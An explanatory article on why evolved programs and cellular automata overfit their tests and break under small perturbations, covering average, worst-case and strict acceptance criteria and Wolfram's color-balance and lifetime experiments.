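# Why evolved programs break when an input changes slightly, and how selection under perturbation can prevent it

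## How evolutionary search works and what it leaves untested

Evolutionary search finds a design, a circuit or a computer program by randomly changing a candidate, scoring the result and keeping the better version, without using gradients. Selection favors only what improves the test score, so an evolved program can pass every test and still fail when one bit of its input changes. One remedy is to test each candidate under small changes during the search. How well that works depends a good deal on what is changed and how the outcome is scored.

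For example, an engineer might want a program that takes ten bits as input and outputs 1 only when all ten are 1. The engineer has 100 tests, including the input of ten ones, and the search returns a program that passes them all but never reads the tenth bit. This program correctly outputs 1 for ten ones, but it still outputs 1 when the tenth bit changes to 0 and the correct output becomes 0. The program is wrong on only that one input out of 1,024, so if the engineer picked the other 99 tests at random, there is about a 90% chance that they don't include it.

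### The search loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists replication, variation and selection as the ingredients of evolution, both in nature and in computers. Replication in a computer means copying a data structure, and variation means altering the copy at random. For selection, engineers usually write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate by how well it does what they want. For a walking robot, the fitness might be the distance it covers before falling.

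*Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) describes a version of the loop that is close to the simplest possible. Each candidate is a logic circuit, stored as a list of integers that specify what every gate computes and where it gets its inputs.

1. Start from a random circuit.
2. Copy it, and change randomly chosen numbers in the copy until a change hits a gate that feeds the output.
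3. Run the copy on the tests and count its wrong answers.
4. If the count is no higher than the old circuit's, the copy replaces the old circuit. Otherwise discard the copy. Return to step 2.

A lower error count means higher fitness. Step 4 uses the simplest acceptance rule in use, which keeps a mutation if fitness does not fall. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram applies the same acceptance rule to cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update step by step under one fixed rule.

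The networks in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (Farheen, Boroda and colleagues, 2026) make a single turn of the loop easy to follow. Each network has two input bits and a number of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both their inputs are 1. A mutation detaches one wire and attaches it somewhere else. Fitness is the share of the four possible input pairs for which the network gives the target's answer, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the paper's illustration, the target is AND, and moving one wire raises a network's fitness from 0.25 to 0.5. The rule for accepting mutations comes from population genetics and is stricter than the simplest one. With a population of 10,000, a mutation that leaves fitness unchanged is accepted only once in 10,000 times.

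Accepting a change that brings no gain may make a later gain possible. Dang and colleagues studied how long the search takes to build the AND of n inputs from D gates. They proved an upper bound on the expected number of evaluations that grows as n × D⁵ when a copy has to be strictly better, and as n × D⁴ when ties also count. Accepting ties brings in redundant wiring, which a later mutation can redirect to an input that the circuit does not yet read. But a mutation that alters a program's answers only on untested inputs also leaves fitness unchanged, and the simplest rule keeps it too, so nothing in the search prevents those answers from changing.

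### What passing the tests leaves open

A specification states everything a correct solution must do. For a task with ten input bits and a yes-or-no answer, it fixes the answer for all 1,024 inputs. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of these inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. A hundred distinct tests fix only 100 of the answers, so 2⁹²⁴ functions (roughly 10²⁷⁸) pass every test, and exactly one of them is correct on the other 924 inputs too.

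This count shows what is possible but not what is likely, because real searches do not draw evenly from the functions that pass. Many functions may be unreachable. In *toyLIFE* (2014), a simplified computer model of genes and proteins, genomes of three genes could in principle express 16,777,216 Boolean functions, but only about 10% of those appear in any genome. The reachable functions are also unevenly distributed. In Farheen and colleagues' networks, the number of mutations a random walk needs to reach a chosen function depends on the size of the network. If the 16 functions of two bits were spread evenly, it would be about 16 at any size. Under selection, the number of mutations needed to get from NAND to AND grew roughly in proportion to the number of gates.

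How much such unevenness helps depends on the building blocks. Suppose the search may use only AND gates, as in the proofs about AND. Ten inputs then allow just 1,023 different functions, one for each set of inputs that the circuit reads. A circuit that reads i of the ten inputs is wrong on exactly 2¹⁰⁻ⁱ − 1 rows of the truth table, so a circuit that reads seven of them is wrong on seven rows. From that formula, about 156 wrong circuits on average would pass a test set made of the ten-ones input and 99 random others. That is far fewer than 2⁹²⁴, and most of the 156 are wrong on only a few rows. This fits the results of Dang and colleagues, who found that evolving AND on samples of the truth table took fewer evaluations and still generalized well.

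Parity is the function that outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd. If the target is parity instead of AND, and programs can use only XOR gates, each of which computes the parity of two bits, then a program that leaves out even one input is wrong on exactly half of all rows. A hundred random tests would almost certainly rule out every such program, so in this restricted family passing the tests nearly guarantees correctness. But every wrong program has the same score on the full table, so the score can't guide the search toward a correct one. Dang and colleagues proved that with few spare gates the search takes exponential time.

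A richer set of gates makes the problem worse for parity. In *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs* (2003), Panait and Luke evolved four-bit parity from AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates, which together can build any Boolean function, and trained on eight of the 16 cases. At least 2⁸ = 256 functions pass those eight cases, and Panait and Luke note that a small sample of this task gives few clues about the rest. They chose it to represent tasks with far too many inputs to test exhaustively, where any search has to sample. A program is overfitted if it fits a fixed sample but not the specification behind it.

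The usual check for overfitting is to estimate the generalization error, the probability that a program is wrong on an input drawn at random from the whole table. This measures how common failures are, but not where they occur. The AND program that never reads its tenth bit has a generalization error of 1 in 1,024, so almost any tester would pass it. Yet its one failure is a single bit flip away from the only input for which it should answer 1.

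Adding tests of the same kind may not help either. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the first two bits are equal in every case the learner sees. The target is either "copy bit one" or "copy bit two". Both rules are correct on all of these cases, so adding more of them can't show which rule is the target. The rules give opposite answers when one of the two bits is flipped, so telling them apart requires a perturbed case and its correct answer.

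### Four things that can change

A perturbation is a small change. A solution is robust if it still meets its specification, or nearly meets it, after a stated kind of perturbation. The kind has to be stated because at least four different things can change.

**The input.** Someone flips a bit or alters a number before the program starts.

A perturbation can change a stored value partway through a run, for instance one cell of a cellular automaton at step 20. The program then has to continue from a state that it might never have reached by itself. In a cellular automaton, the starting row is both the input and the first state, so changes to the input and changes to the state overlap.

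A program's surroundings can change, as when a robot controller encounters a different floor or starts from a different position. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) distinguishes this from noisy measurement. Noise obscures a candidate's single true fitness, whereas a candidate tested in N different environments can have up to N different true fitness values. Methods for reducing the number of evaluations needed under noise do not carry over directly to varied environments.

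A mutation, a copying error or a loose manufacturing tolerance can alter the evolved solution itself. *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) measured robustness to this kind of change in self-copying programs by trying every possible change of a single instruction and taking the fraction that did no harm. For the hand-written starting program, about 0.5% of changes were harmless. In a version of redcode, an older language, more than 99.7% of changes to executed instructions did damage.

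A program's robustness to changes in its code isn't evidence that it is robust to changes in its input. Ofria and colleagues point out that programs with a lot of junk code score higher on their measure because a change to junk does nothing. Farheen and colleagues note that moving a wire that isn't on any path to the output never alters a network's answers. Adding a thousand idle gates to the faulty AND program would make nearly every mutation harmless, but the program would still fail on the same flipped bit. Panait and Luke call tolerance of code changes "genotypic" robustness and good performance across inputs "phenotypic" robustness.

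### Same output or correct output

People often use robustness to mean that a program's output stays the same when its input changes slightly, which is the wrong requirement for some tasks. Gourdeau and colleagues precisely define both this standard and an alternative. Let h be the program, c the correct function, x an original input, and z any input within a set number of bit flips of x. The first standard requires h(z) = c(x) for every such z, so the output must remain the right answer to the original input. The second requires h(z) = c(z), so the output must be right for the changed input.

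In ten-bit parity, flipping any bit changes the number of ones by one, so the correct answer changes at all 1,024 inputs. A perfect parity program therefore fails the same-output standard everywhere, while a program that always outputs 0 meets it everywhere and is wrong half the time. Correctness and the same-output standard conflict much less for AND, because a single flip can change the correct answer at only 11 of the 1,024 inputs, which are the input of ten ones and the ten inputs with exactly one zero.

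The same-output and correct-output standards differ more as perturbations get larger. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the permitted flips can turn any input into any other, a program with constant output is best by the same-output standard, but only a program that matches the target on every input meets the correct-output standard.

The same-output standard remains in use because it is easy to apply. A tester needs only the known answer to x and can then try as many variations as time allows. The correct-output standard requires the right answer to every variation, which is easy to get for parity but may be very hard to get for a task that exists only as a list of examples. When the specification guarantees that small changes don't affect the answer, the two standards agree, so testing for the same output is enough.

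### Scoring a candidate under perturbation

Perturbation-tested selection scores each candidate on the original case and under perturbations. Let f(p, δ) be the fitness of candidate p under perturbation δ, with δ = 0 for the original case, and let δ₁, …, δₖ be the perturbations tried.

Average fitness is the mean score:

A(p) = (f(p, δ₁) + … + f(p, δₖ)) / k

*A Novel Dual-Stage Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Robust Solutions* (2024) uses the continuous form, which integrates over all the points near a solution and divides by the size of that neighborhood.

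Worst-case fitness is the lowest score:

W(p) = min( f(p, δ₁), …, f(p, δₖ) )

On the input of ten ones, with the ten single-bit flips as perturbations and a score of 1 for each correct answer, the faulty AND program gets nine right, so its average score is A = 0.9 and its worst-case score is W = 0. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that good expected performance doesn't guarantee good performance in any single case. Averaging can also change which solution is optimal. The worst case is harder to measure. In practice, one takes the minimum score over randomly sampled perturbations, as *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for Robust Linear Optimization* (2019) suggests, which can overestimate the true worst-case score but never underestimate it. Three different flips sampled at random from the ten would miss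 the one that causes the failure 70% of the time.

The third criterion is an acceptance rule and replaces step 4 of the loop. Wolfram, in *What's Special about Life?* (2025), used it on cellular automata that had to end with four colors in equal amounts. A mutant p′ replaces its parent only if neither it nor any perturbed version of it scores lower than before:

f(p′, δ) ≥ F for δ = 0 and for each of δ₁, …, δₖ

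Here F is the fitness before the mutation, though Wolfram's wording is somewhat ambiguous about what "before" refers to. If F is the parent's score on the original case, and the parent does very well there but badly elsewhere, its offspring may never reach F under perturbation, and the search can stall. If each perturbed mutant only has to match its parent under the same perturbation, progress is easier, though a mutant that does worse under one perturbation is still rejected even if it does better under another.

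### Exact and robust at once

An exact solution meets the stated goal with no remaining error. If robustness means still giving the correct output when the input changes, exactness and robustness don't conflict in principle, because a program that is right on every input is also right on every perturbed one, as Gourdeau and colleagues observe. But in many searches the goal covers only a single case, such as one starting row or one room, and a solution can be exact on that case and wrong on a slightly different one. A truth table also doesn't cover changes to the running state, the surroundings or the program itself, so a program that gets every row right may still fail under them.

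Kinnunen and colleagues set an acceptable level of quality and look for the solution that stays above it under the largest perturbation. That solution can lie arbitrarily far from the one with the highest score. One has to establish for each task whether a single solution is both the most robust and the highest-scoring, and whether a search would find it.

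## Cellular automata evolved to produce four colors in equal amounts

In *What's Special about Life?*, Wolfram evolved cellular automata whose final row had to contain four colors in equal amounts. The search found exact solutions, but changing a single cell usually spoiled them. When he added perturbations to the search, it found solutions that were exact, robust, and simple-looking. He thinks solutions selected for both exactness and robustness rarely behave in complicated ways.

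### The task and the search

Each automaton is a row of cells in four colors, one of which is the blank background. At every step, each cell takes a new color that depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form 4³ = 64 neighborhoods, and a rule lists the outcome for each. A blank cell between two blank cells has to stay blank, so 63 outcomes are free to vary. That makes 4⁶³ possible rules, or about 10³⁸.

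Every run starts from one colored cell and lasts 50 steps. The pattern can widen by at most one cell on each side per step, so the final row is up to 50 + 1 + 50 = 101 cells wide. These 101 cells are the output, and the colors may appear in any order. Equal counts are impossible because 101 isn't divisible by 4, so a solution counts as exact if it has 26 cells of one color and 25 of each of the others.

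The search begins with a null rule, under which every pattern dies out immediately. A mutation changes one of the rule's 63 outcomes to one of the three other colors, so each rule has 189 possible mutants. Wolfram keeps a mutant if it is no further from the goal than the rule it came from. He reports that the color goal yields solutions "rather quickly". For several other goals, he ran 10,000 such steps.

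He plotted the number of cells of each color at successive steps for three of these solutions. One has a simple-looking pattern, and its counts are as close to equal at every step as an odd number of cells allows. The other two have equal counts at step 50 but not at the steps just before and after it, so they seem to work by accident.

Such accidents are fairly likely. Suppose that a rule produces random-looking rows, in which each of the 101 cells is equally likely to have any of the four colors. The probability that a row is exact is then the number of arrangements with the right counts divided by the number of all arrangements:

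P = 4 × 101! / (26! × 25! × 25! × 25! × 4¹⁰¹) ≈ 0.0039

This is about one row in 256, so a search that tries thousands of mutants can easily find one by chance. The first goal in Wolfram's essay requires the output to consist of three equal blocks of different colors, which fixes the color of every cell. A random row would meet that goal only about once in 4¹⁰¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁶⁰ tries. In the run he describes, the search took about 4,000 steps to meet the goal exactly, and the final pattern was almost completely simple even though the search used no perturbations.

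### How far one changed cell can spread

When Wolfram recolored one cell in a solution to the color task, the change typically spread into a growing region and left the final row with far from equal amounts of the four colors. He calls all the solutions fragile in this sense, apparently including the simple-looking one that has equal counts at every step.

A cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors, so a change can spread at most one cell to each side per step. A change at step s can therefore affect at most 2 × (50 − s) + 1 cells of the output, which is 21 cells for a change at step 40 and 61 for one at step 20. A change to the starting cell can affect all 101.

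Whether a change gets that far depends on the rule. In *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata*, Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo (1992) note that a changed cell in an automaton with two colors, 0 and 1, can recover, persist or spread. Under rule 232, one of the 256 possible rules, each cell takes the majority color among itself and its two neighbors, so a lone changed cell in a uniform row reverts after one step. Under rule 204, each cell keeps its color, so a single flipped cell is still the only difference at step 50.

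Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbors differ and 0 if they are equal, which is the XOR of the neighbors. The effect of flipping a cell is the set of cells that differ between a run with the flip and a run without it. Because XOR works like addition without carrying, these differences themselves follow rule 90, whatever the rest of the row contains. One difference produces two at the next step, one on each side. A step later, each of those produces two, but the two that land on the original position cancel, leaving only the differences two cells to the left and right. Cancellation also leaves exactly two differences after 4, 8, 16, 32 or any higher power of two steps, one on each side, as many cells from the original position as steps have passed.

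Since 50 = 32 + 16 + 2, three jumps cover the whole run:

1. After 32 steps there are two marks, 32 cells to the left and right of the flipped cell.
2. After 16 more steps each mark has become two, so there are four, at distances of 16 and 48 on each side.
3. After the last two steps there are eight, at distances of 14, 18, 46 and 50 on each side.

In general, a flipped cell alters 2ᵏ cells at step t, where k is the number of ones in t written in binary. Fifty is 110010 in binary, so k = 3 and eight cells differ. The number can fall from one step to the next, as it does from 32 at step 47 (101111) to four at step 48 (110000). For an additive automaton on a two-dimensional grid, *Modelling reliability of reversible circuits with 2D second-order cellular automata* (2023) gives the formula 4ᵏ, or 64 cells at step 50.

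A region of change can thus span the whole output while most of its cells stay the same. The number of altered cells doesn't determine the score either, because the color goal depends only on totals. The eight flips under rule 90 could raise the number of ones by eight, lower it by eight, or leave it unchanged if half of them go each way. In a random-looking four-color pattern, there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. If a change reaches every cell and effectively redraws the row at random, the new row has exactly equal amounts of the four colors about once in 256 times, and each color typically misses its target by three or four cells.

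A changed cell can also create neighborhoods that never occurred in the original run. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram found that the pattern of a three-color automaton evolved for lifetime used only 18 of the 26 free outcomes in its rule. The other eight could take any of 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of values without altering the pattern, so selection could not favor one combination over another. Recoloring one cell alters three neighborhoods, and any of them may use an outcome that never affected fitness. A very regular pattern probably uses few of its rule's 63 free outcomes, which may be why even the solution with equal counts at every step was fragile.

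### Selection with perturbations

To get more robust rules, Wolfram switched to the stricter acceptance test from the previous section. After running each mutant normally, he ran it a few more times, with a different perturbation each time, and kept it only if none of its scores was lower than the fitness before the mutation.

The essay gives no formula for the score, but suppose a row's error is the number of cells that would have to be recolored to give equal amounts of the four colors. Suppose also that the current rule has an error of 4. A mutant has an error of 2 in the ordinary run, and errors of 3, 4 and 9 under three perturbations. The original search would keep this mutant because 2 is less than 4, but the new search discards it because 9 is more than 4. Another mutant has an error of 4 in the ordinary run and errors of 3, 4 and 4 under perturbation. The new search keeps this one,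 even though it does no better than the current rule in the ordinary run.

When Wolfram perturbed the final rule of such a search, the result didn't "change much". Read literally, his acceptance rule seems to imply a stronger result. Suppose the current rule is already exact, with 26 red cells and 25 of each other color, and a perturbation permanently recolors one output cell. Recoloring a red cell keeps the row exact, because red drops to 25 and another color rises to 26. Recoloring any other cell reduces its color to 24 and lowers the score. Only 78 of the 303 ways to recolor one output cell are therefore harmless. A mutant of an exact rule can pass only if, in every perturbed run, the change either disappears or leaves the totals as good as before. A rule that freezes changes in place, as rule 204 does, would usually fail.

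One likely reason for the weaker result is that the first exact mutant in a search has a parent that isn't exact. If the parent's error was 2, the mutant can be accepted with errors of up to 2 in its perturbed runs, which allows small scars. Only later mutants have to be exact under every perturbation, and the search may stop before any of them replaces the first. Another possible reason is that the few perturbations he tried didn't include the ones that leave scars.

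### What a few perturbations can miss

Suppose that a fraction q of all possible perturbations would make a mutant fail, and that the search picks k perturbations at random. The probability that it misses every harmful one is (1 − q)ᵏ. To have at least a 95% chance of picking a harmful one, the search needs

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For q = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so it takes 299 tests. Wolfram says only that he applied "a few" perturbations at each step, so the table uses five as an example.

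| Share of perturbations that are harmful | Chance that five tests miss them all | Tests needed for a 95% chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

Wolfram reports that changing one cell typically ruins an ordinary solution. If so, testing each solution under just five perturbations would eliminate most ordinary ones, but it would rarely eliminate a rule that fails under one perturbation in a hundred.

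The final check in this task can test every possible one-cell change instead of a sample. The rows from the start through step 49 contain at most 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99 = 2,500 cells. Each cell can change to three other colors, which makes 7,500 possible changes, and 1% of these is 75. Testing one finished rule on all 7,500 takes that many runs of 50 steps, which is little computation. Testing every mutant this way in a search of 10,000 steps would take 75 million runs. Sampling during the search and testing only the final rule exhaustively would take less computation.

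The formula also applies to a single mutant, whereas a search tries many and keeps the ones that pass. Suppose half of all perturbations are harmful to a certain kind of exact solution. Each such solution has a 3% chance of passing five tests. If the search comes across 100 of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. That solution then stays in place until a mutant passes. If a later mutant with the same weakness fails its tests, the search discards the mutant but keeps the parent, which would have failed them too. Retesting the parent under each new set of perturbations would expose the weakness.

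### Why robust, exact solutions look simple

The robust, exact solutions in Wolfram's essay look simple, which he says is common. When he relaxed the demand for exactness even a little, more complex patterns quickly returned. He explains this with computational irreducibility, his term for behavior that can be predicted only by running the system step by step. By contrast, the spread of a flipped cell under rule 90 is reducible, because the binary digits of 50 are enough to show that eight cells will differ after 50 steps.

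Wolfram sees irreducibility as a strong push toward unpredictability and apparent randomness, which a system must restrain to achieve a simple goal. Requiring a solution to be both robust and exact, he writes, "forces out" irreducibility and leaves only patterns that are easy to predict. In *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, by contrast, he selected automata for patterns that were as tall or as wide as possible, without perturbation tests, and most of those that reached high fitness did so in complicated ways that were hard to understand.

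His explanation is plausible because exactly equal amounts rarely arise by chance. If every perturbation redrew the whole output at random, one run would produce equal amounts about once in 256 times. The ordinary run and three perturbed runs would all do so about once in 256⁴ times, or once in four billion, so a search with 10,000 steps would be very unlikely to find such a rule. If a rule erases changes, however, its perturbed runs all end in the same row as the ordinary run, so all four outputs are equal whenever the ordinary one is.

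Allowing one misplaced cell raises the share of random rows that qualify from 0.4% to 2.6%. The chance that all four runs qualify then rises about 2,000-fold, to roughly one in two million. That is still too small for luck alone to explain the complex patterns that return. But an exact rule can now pass with any one output cell recolored, so it no longer has to erase changes completely. The estimated chance that all four runs qualify is rough, because a perturbation late in the run can redraw only a small part of the output, which improves the odds.

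By this reasoning, the patterns are simple because the search imposes several strict conditions at once, and perturbations are only one way to impose them. Some of Wolfram's other results support this. The three-block goal produced an almost completely simple pattern without any perturbations. In another experiment, irreducibility seemed to disappear gradually as he raised the share of red cells required across the whole pattern. A useful control would be to evolve automata, without perturbations, to have equal color counts at each of steps 47 to 50. If their patterns looked just as simple, the number of conditions would be a better explanation than robustness.

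A regular pattern doesn't show whether an automaton would recover from a change, as the fragile solution with equal counts at every step suggests. Bagnoli and colleagues measured how fast changes multiply by following each changed cell separately, so that changes can't cancel. By their measure, the number of changes stays constant under rule 204, doubles at every step under rule 90 and triples under rule 150. The logarithm of this growth factor is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when changes multiply. *Cellular Automata* reports that automata with disordered patterns have a positive exponent for almost all starting rows, whereas the exponents of simple automata range from minus infinity, where changes vanish, to positive values.

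There is better evidence that robust automata tend to be simple, at least among the smallest ones. Bagnoli and colleagues added a little noise by swapping the colors of a few randomly chosen pairs of cells at each step. Some rules then settled into states where single changes die out, and all of these rules had produced uniform or periodic patterns before the noise was added. Changes kept spreading under the disordered rules almost as before. But these two-color rules have only eight outcomes each, so the results don't show what a four-color rule with 63 free outcomes can do.

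Wolfram's evidence on this consists of pictures. He doesn't say how many searches produced a robust, exact solution, or how many of those solutions looked complex. For the three-block goal, he reports that only a small fraction of searches ended in a perfect solution when he made one mutation at a time, and that more mutations per step helped. Elsewhere in the essay, he measures a pattern's regularity by its compressed length. With the block goals, this length first rose during the search and then fell as the patterns became more regular. Running the color search many times with and without perturbations, and comparing the compressed lengths, would show how strong the effect is. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) builds on Wolfram's approach but scores automata by lifetime, so its results don't test the color experiment.

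The closest comparison with larger rules is *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), which used a different kind of search, gradient descent, to train two-color automata on a square grid. Each cell reads a block of nine cells, so a rule specifies 512 outcomes. The task was to remember one bit, stored as the majority color, while noise kept recoloring cells. Rules were trained to erase large patches of errors under noise, and 37 of 1,000 training runs produced a robust memory. One of these automata works only when there is some noise, because without it small islands of the wrong color can last forever. Wolfram's search would reject this automaton, since there the unperturbed run has to succeed too.

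All 37 rules simply keep most of the grid in one color, so they don't show whether complex behavior can also be robust. Pajouheshgar and colleagues call it an outstanding problem how complex an automaton must be for its behavior to be both complex and robust. They suggest Péter Gács's noise-resistant automata as possible starting points, but describe them as extremely complicated. If such behavior requires designs of that kind, single random mutations to a 63-outcome rule are unlikely to find it. Robust solutions would then look simple because the search can't reach complex ones, even if they exist in larger automata.

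## Cellular automata evolved for lifetime and then disturbed

An automaton with a complicated pattern can tolerate many one-cell changes if the goal it evolved for is loose enough. In *Towards a Computational Formalization for Foundations of Medicine* (2025), Wolfram disturbed an automaton evolved to last as long as possible without lasting forever. The automaton stood for a simplified organism, and the perturbations stood for diseases. Most changes left a lasting mark on the pattern, but the most common lifetime after a change was still the original one. One reason is that many different patterns can have the same lifetime. Another is that Wolfram had already selected this automaton for its lifetime under perturbation.

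### One changed cell

The automaton uses the same kind of rule as those in the color experiment and, like them, starts from a single cell. Its irregular pattern dies out after 101 steps, leaving every cell blank.

A perturbation recolors one cell of the pattern at one step, after which the rule runs as usual. *Biomedicine 24a*, one of the project's notebooks on the code-sharing site Wolfram Cloud, lists all 4,383 possible perturbations, each as a step, a position and a new color. Each cell has three possible new colors, so the perturbations cover 1,461 cells. The pattern is about 14 cells wide on average.

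The most common lifetime among the perturbed patterns was still 101 steps. The median was 106, so about half of them outlived the original by at least five steps. But about 5% were narrower than the original at step 25, and half of these were dead by about step 57. Another 1% had died before step 25.

Only 380 of the 4,383 perturbations (8.7%) healed, meaning the pattern essentially returned to its original course. Many of these vanished within a step or two, though some caused fairly large changes first. The pattern's leftmost reach was much less sensitive, and stayed the same in 84% of cases. This is partly because a change may start too far from the left edge to reach it in time, or come after the pattern has reached its leftmost point.

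### Two and three changed cells

With more perturbations, the automaton became much less reliable.

| Cells changed | Possible combinations | Lifetimes | Endless growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,383 | Peak at 101 | No count given |
| 2 | 9,603,153 | Much broader distribution | 7 combinations, or about one in 1.4 million |
| 3 | About 14 billion | Peak at 101 almost gone, new peak at near-immediate death | About one in 300,000 |

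Endless growth here means the pattern never dies and keeps getting larger. Wolfram also found patterns that live forever without growing, including one that repeats every 25 steps. Many others were still alive after 300 steps but had died by step 500.

The single-cell change that Wolfram describes early in the essay as causing "essentially unbounded" growth probably just produced a very long-lived pattern. Each single change belongs to 4,382 pairs, and a second change would rarely stop a pattern that was already growing without limit. If any single change caused endless growth, far more than seven pairs would cause it too.

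The seven pairs also account for much of the endless growth under three changes. Each triple contains three pairs, so if a third change never stopped the growth, about one triple in 457,000 would cause endless growth because it contains one of the seven. The reported rate is higher, so at least a third of the cases seem to require all three changes.

Failures this rare are very hard to catch by sampling. By the formula from the previous section, a sample would need about 4.1 million randomly chosen pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven.

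### Why a coarse goal can survive

If a cellular automaton recovers completely from a perturbation, its run becomes identical to the original from then on. It therefore still meets any goal the original met that depends only on the end of the run, however exact the goal is.

A perturbed run can also keep its original lifetime without healing back to the original row. It only has to reach a row with the right number of steps left, and many different rows have the same number. For example, shifting a whole row one cell to the left changes the position of every later cell but not the step at which the pattern dies.

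Willem Nielsen, a researcher at the Wolfram Institute who helped with the code, described a likely mechanism in Thoughtforms Life's *Cellular automata and models of health and disease*, a podcast conversation with the biologist Michael Levin. The robust automata look random at first, then settle into a fixed final form that leads to a kind of programmed death. Suppose this form is a solid block 40 cells wide that loses one cell from each side per step. It will last 20 more steps regardless of what happened before it formed. An earlier perturbation changes the lifetime only if it alters the block's width or the time at which it forms, and making the block two cells wider adds only one step. The seven pairs that make the 101-step automaton grow forever show that Nielsen's claim that these automata always die, whatever the initial conditions, is too strong for that automaton.

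Wolfram found it much easier to restore a disturbed automaton's lifetime than its pattern. He took one perturbation that greatly shortened the automaton's life and tried all 1,554 possible second perturbations. A few brought the lifetime back to exactly 101 steps, but only one of these, applied soon after the first perturbation, also restored the original pattern.

The search is even more lenient because it accepts any finite lifetime that is long enough. A perturbed run that lasts 106 steps is as acceptable as one that lasts 101. In the color experiment, the colors have to balance at one particular step, and an error in either direction counts against a rule. Weeks (2010) similarly argues for loose goals in *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, suggesting that being "good enough, enough of the time" may produce more robust solutions more quickly.

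To separate the effect of the coarse goal from that of selection under perturbation, one would have to perturb automata selected for lifetime alone and plot the same distribution. The project's early notebooks hint at what this might show. *Biomedicine 01* experiments on a three-color automaton while still asking whether one that resists perturbation could be evolved. *Biomedicine 02* remarks that this automaton "heals itself" after a change at step 9. Some tolerance seems to arise without selection for it, but this is one example, and the notes don't give the share of changes that healed.

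### Selection for lifetime under perturbation

The search that produced the 101-step automaton worked much like the color search with perturbations. A mutant's fitness was its shortest lifetime across one ordinary run and several randomly perturbed ones. For instance, if the runs lasted 101, 85 and 60 steps, the fitness was 60. Any run that seemed to go on forever disqualified the mutant.

*Mean clusters*, another of the project's notebooks, contains the code and output for the search, which tried 2,000 mutations. The search gave each mutant one perturbed run for every ten steps of its undisturbed lifetime, rounded up, and changed one cell in each run. Fitness rose slowly to 15, jumped to 37, and then reached 60, 68, 84 and finally 101.

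The final fitness equals the ordinary lifetime, so when the search accepted this rule, all 11 of its perturbed runs must have lasted at least 101 steps. But some of the full set of 4,383 perturbations kill the pattern much sooner, so the rule passed partly by luck. A rule that dies early under one perturbation in ten has a 31% chance of passing all 11 tests.

The researchers chose this automaton from many searches, which made a lucky result more likely. *Recovering Evolution Sequences* reports 5,000 searches and lists the 37 that ended with a fitness above 100. The list includes number 2,845, whose random seed matches that of the search that produced the 101-step automaton.

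Wolfram concludes that requiring robustness considerably reduces the lifetimes a search can reach. He shows an automaton of the same kind, evolved without perturbations, that lives much longer. His earlier searches for lifetime alone produced patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps.

Some of this loss may come from how the search tests mutants. A mutant that lives 60 steps is tested in six perturbed runs, but one that lives 190 steps is tested in 19. If one perturbation in ten is harmful to each, the first passes all its tests 53% of the time and the second 14%. In a separate notebook on Wolfram Cloud, the researchers tried five perturbed runs for every mutant, whatever its lifetime, and one search reached a fitness of 190. That is only one search, and they may have picked it for its result.

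The time limit may matter too. A version of the search that Nielsen, Wolfram and Hammock published in *PerturbedCellularAutomaton* runs each pattern for 200 steps and treats any pattern still alive then as endless. A rule can therefore fail because a perturbation makes its pattern die at step 250 instead of within the limit.

### Independent work on the lifetime model

The 37 successes in 5,000 searches don't show how much harder it is to evolve robust rules, because long lifetimes are hard to reach even without perturbations and there was no matching set of ordinary searches for comparison. Houghton evolved populations of 100 three-color rules for lifetime. When the rules changed only by mutation, the longest-lived rule in each population lasted a median of 40 steps. When he arranged the rules in groups of four, scored each group by its total lifetime and bred new rules from the best group,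 the median rose to 48.5.

It rose to 149 when he scored each group by its longest-lived member. This protects weaker rules that share a group with a strong one, so the population stays more varied. In one typical trial with total scores, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same lifetime of 52 steps. In a trial that scored groups by their longest-lived member, only 29 shared the most common lifetime, 167 steps. Houghton's results confirm that the lifetime model works outside Wolfram's research group and that the search method greatly affects the lifetimes reached. But he never perturbed a running pattern, so his results don't test whether selection can make automata robust.

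Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *The Evolution of Robustness* describes separate experiments in which researchers evolved cellular automata for a different kind of behavior and could measure robustness as it evolved. The community projects on the Wolfram Institute's *Biological Foundations* page are more similar to the lifetime model. One applies it to totalistic rules, under which a cell's next color depends only on the sum of the colors in its neighborhood, and another selects automata for a target shape. Because these projects come from Wolfram's institute, they aren't independent checks.

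### More regular, but not completely

Nielsen, in *Biology 101*, reports that selecting for lifetime under perturbation favors "more (not complete) reducibility", meaning the patterns become somewhat easier to predict. His example is an automaton with a large yellow blade that helps it live long despite changes. Wolfram compared several automata evolved this way and saw that the simpler ones tended to be disrupted less. Nielsen and colleagues also say that rules that "age" are particularly robust, which fits the idea of a fixed final form.

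As in the color experiment, the evidence for greater regularity is mostly pictures. But it makes sense that the lifetime goal would leave more disorder than the goal of exactly equal colors. It doesn't constrain how the pattern looks before it ends, so the early part can be irregular as long as it usually leads to the same kind of ending. Nielsen similarly notes that when evolution selects for lifetime alone, separate searches arrive at very different mechanisms, which suggests that selection doesn't determine most details of a pattern.

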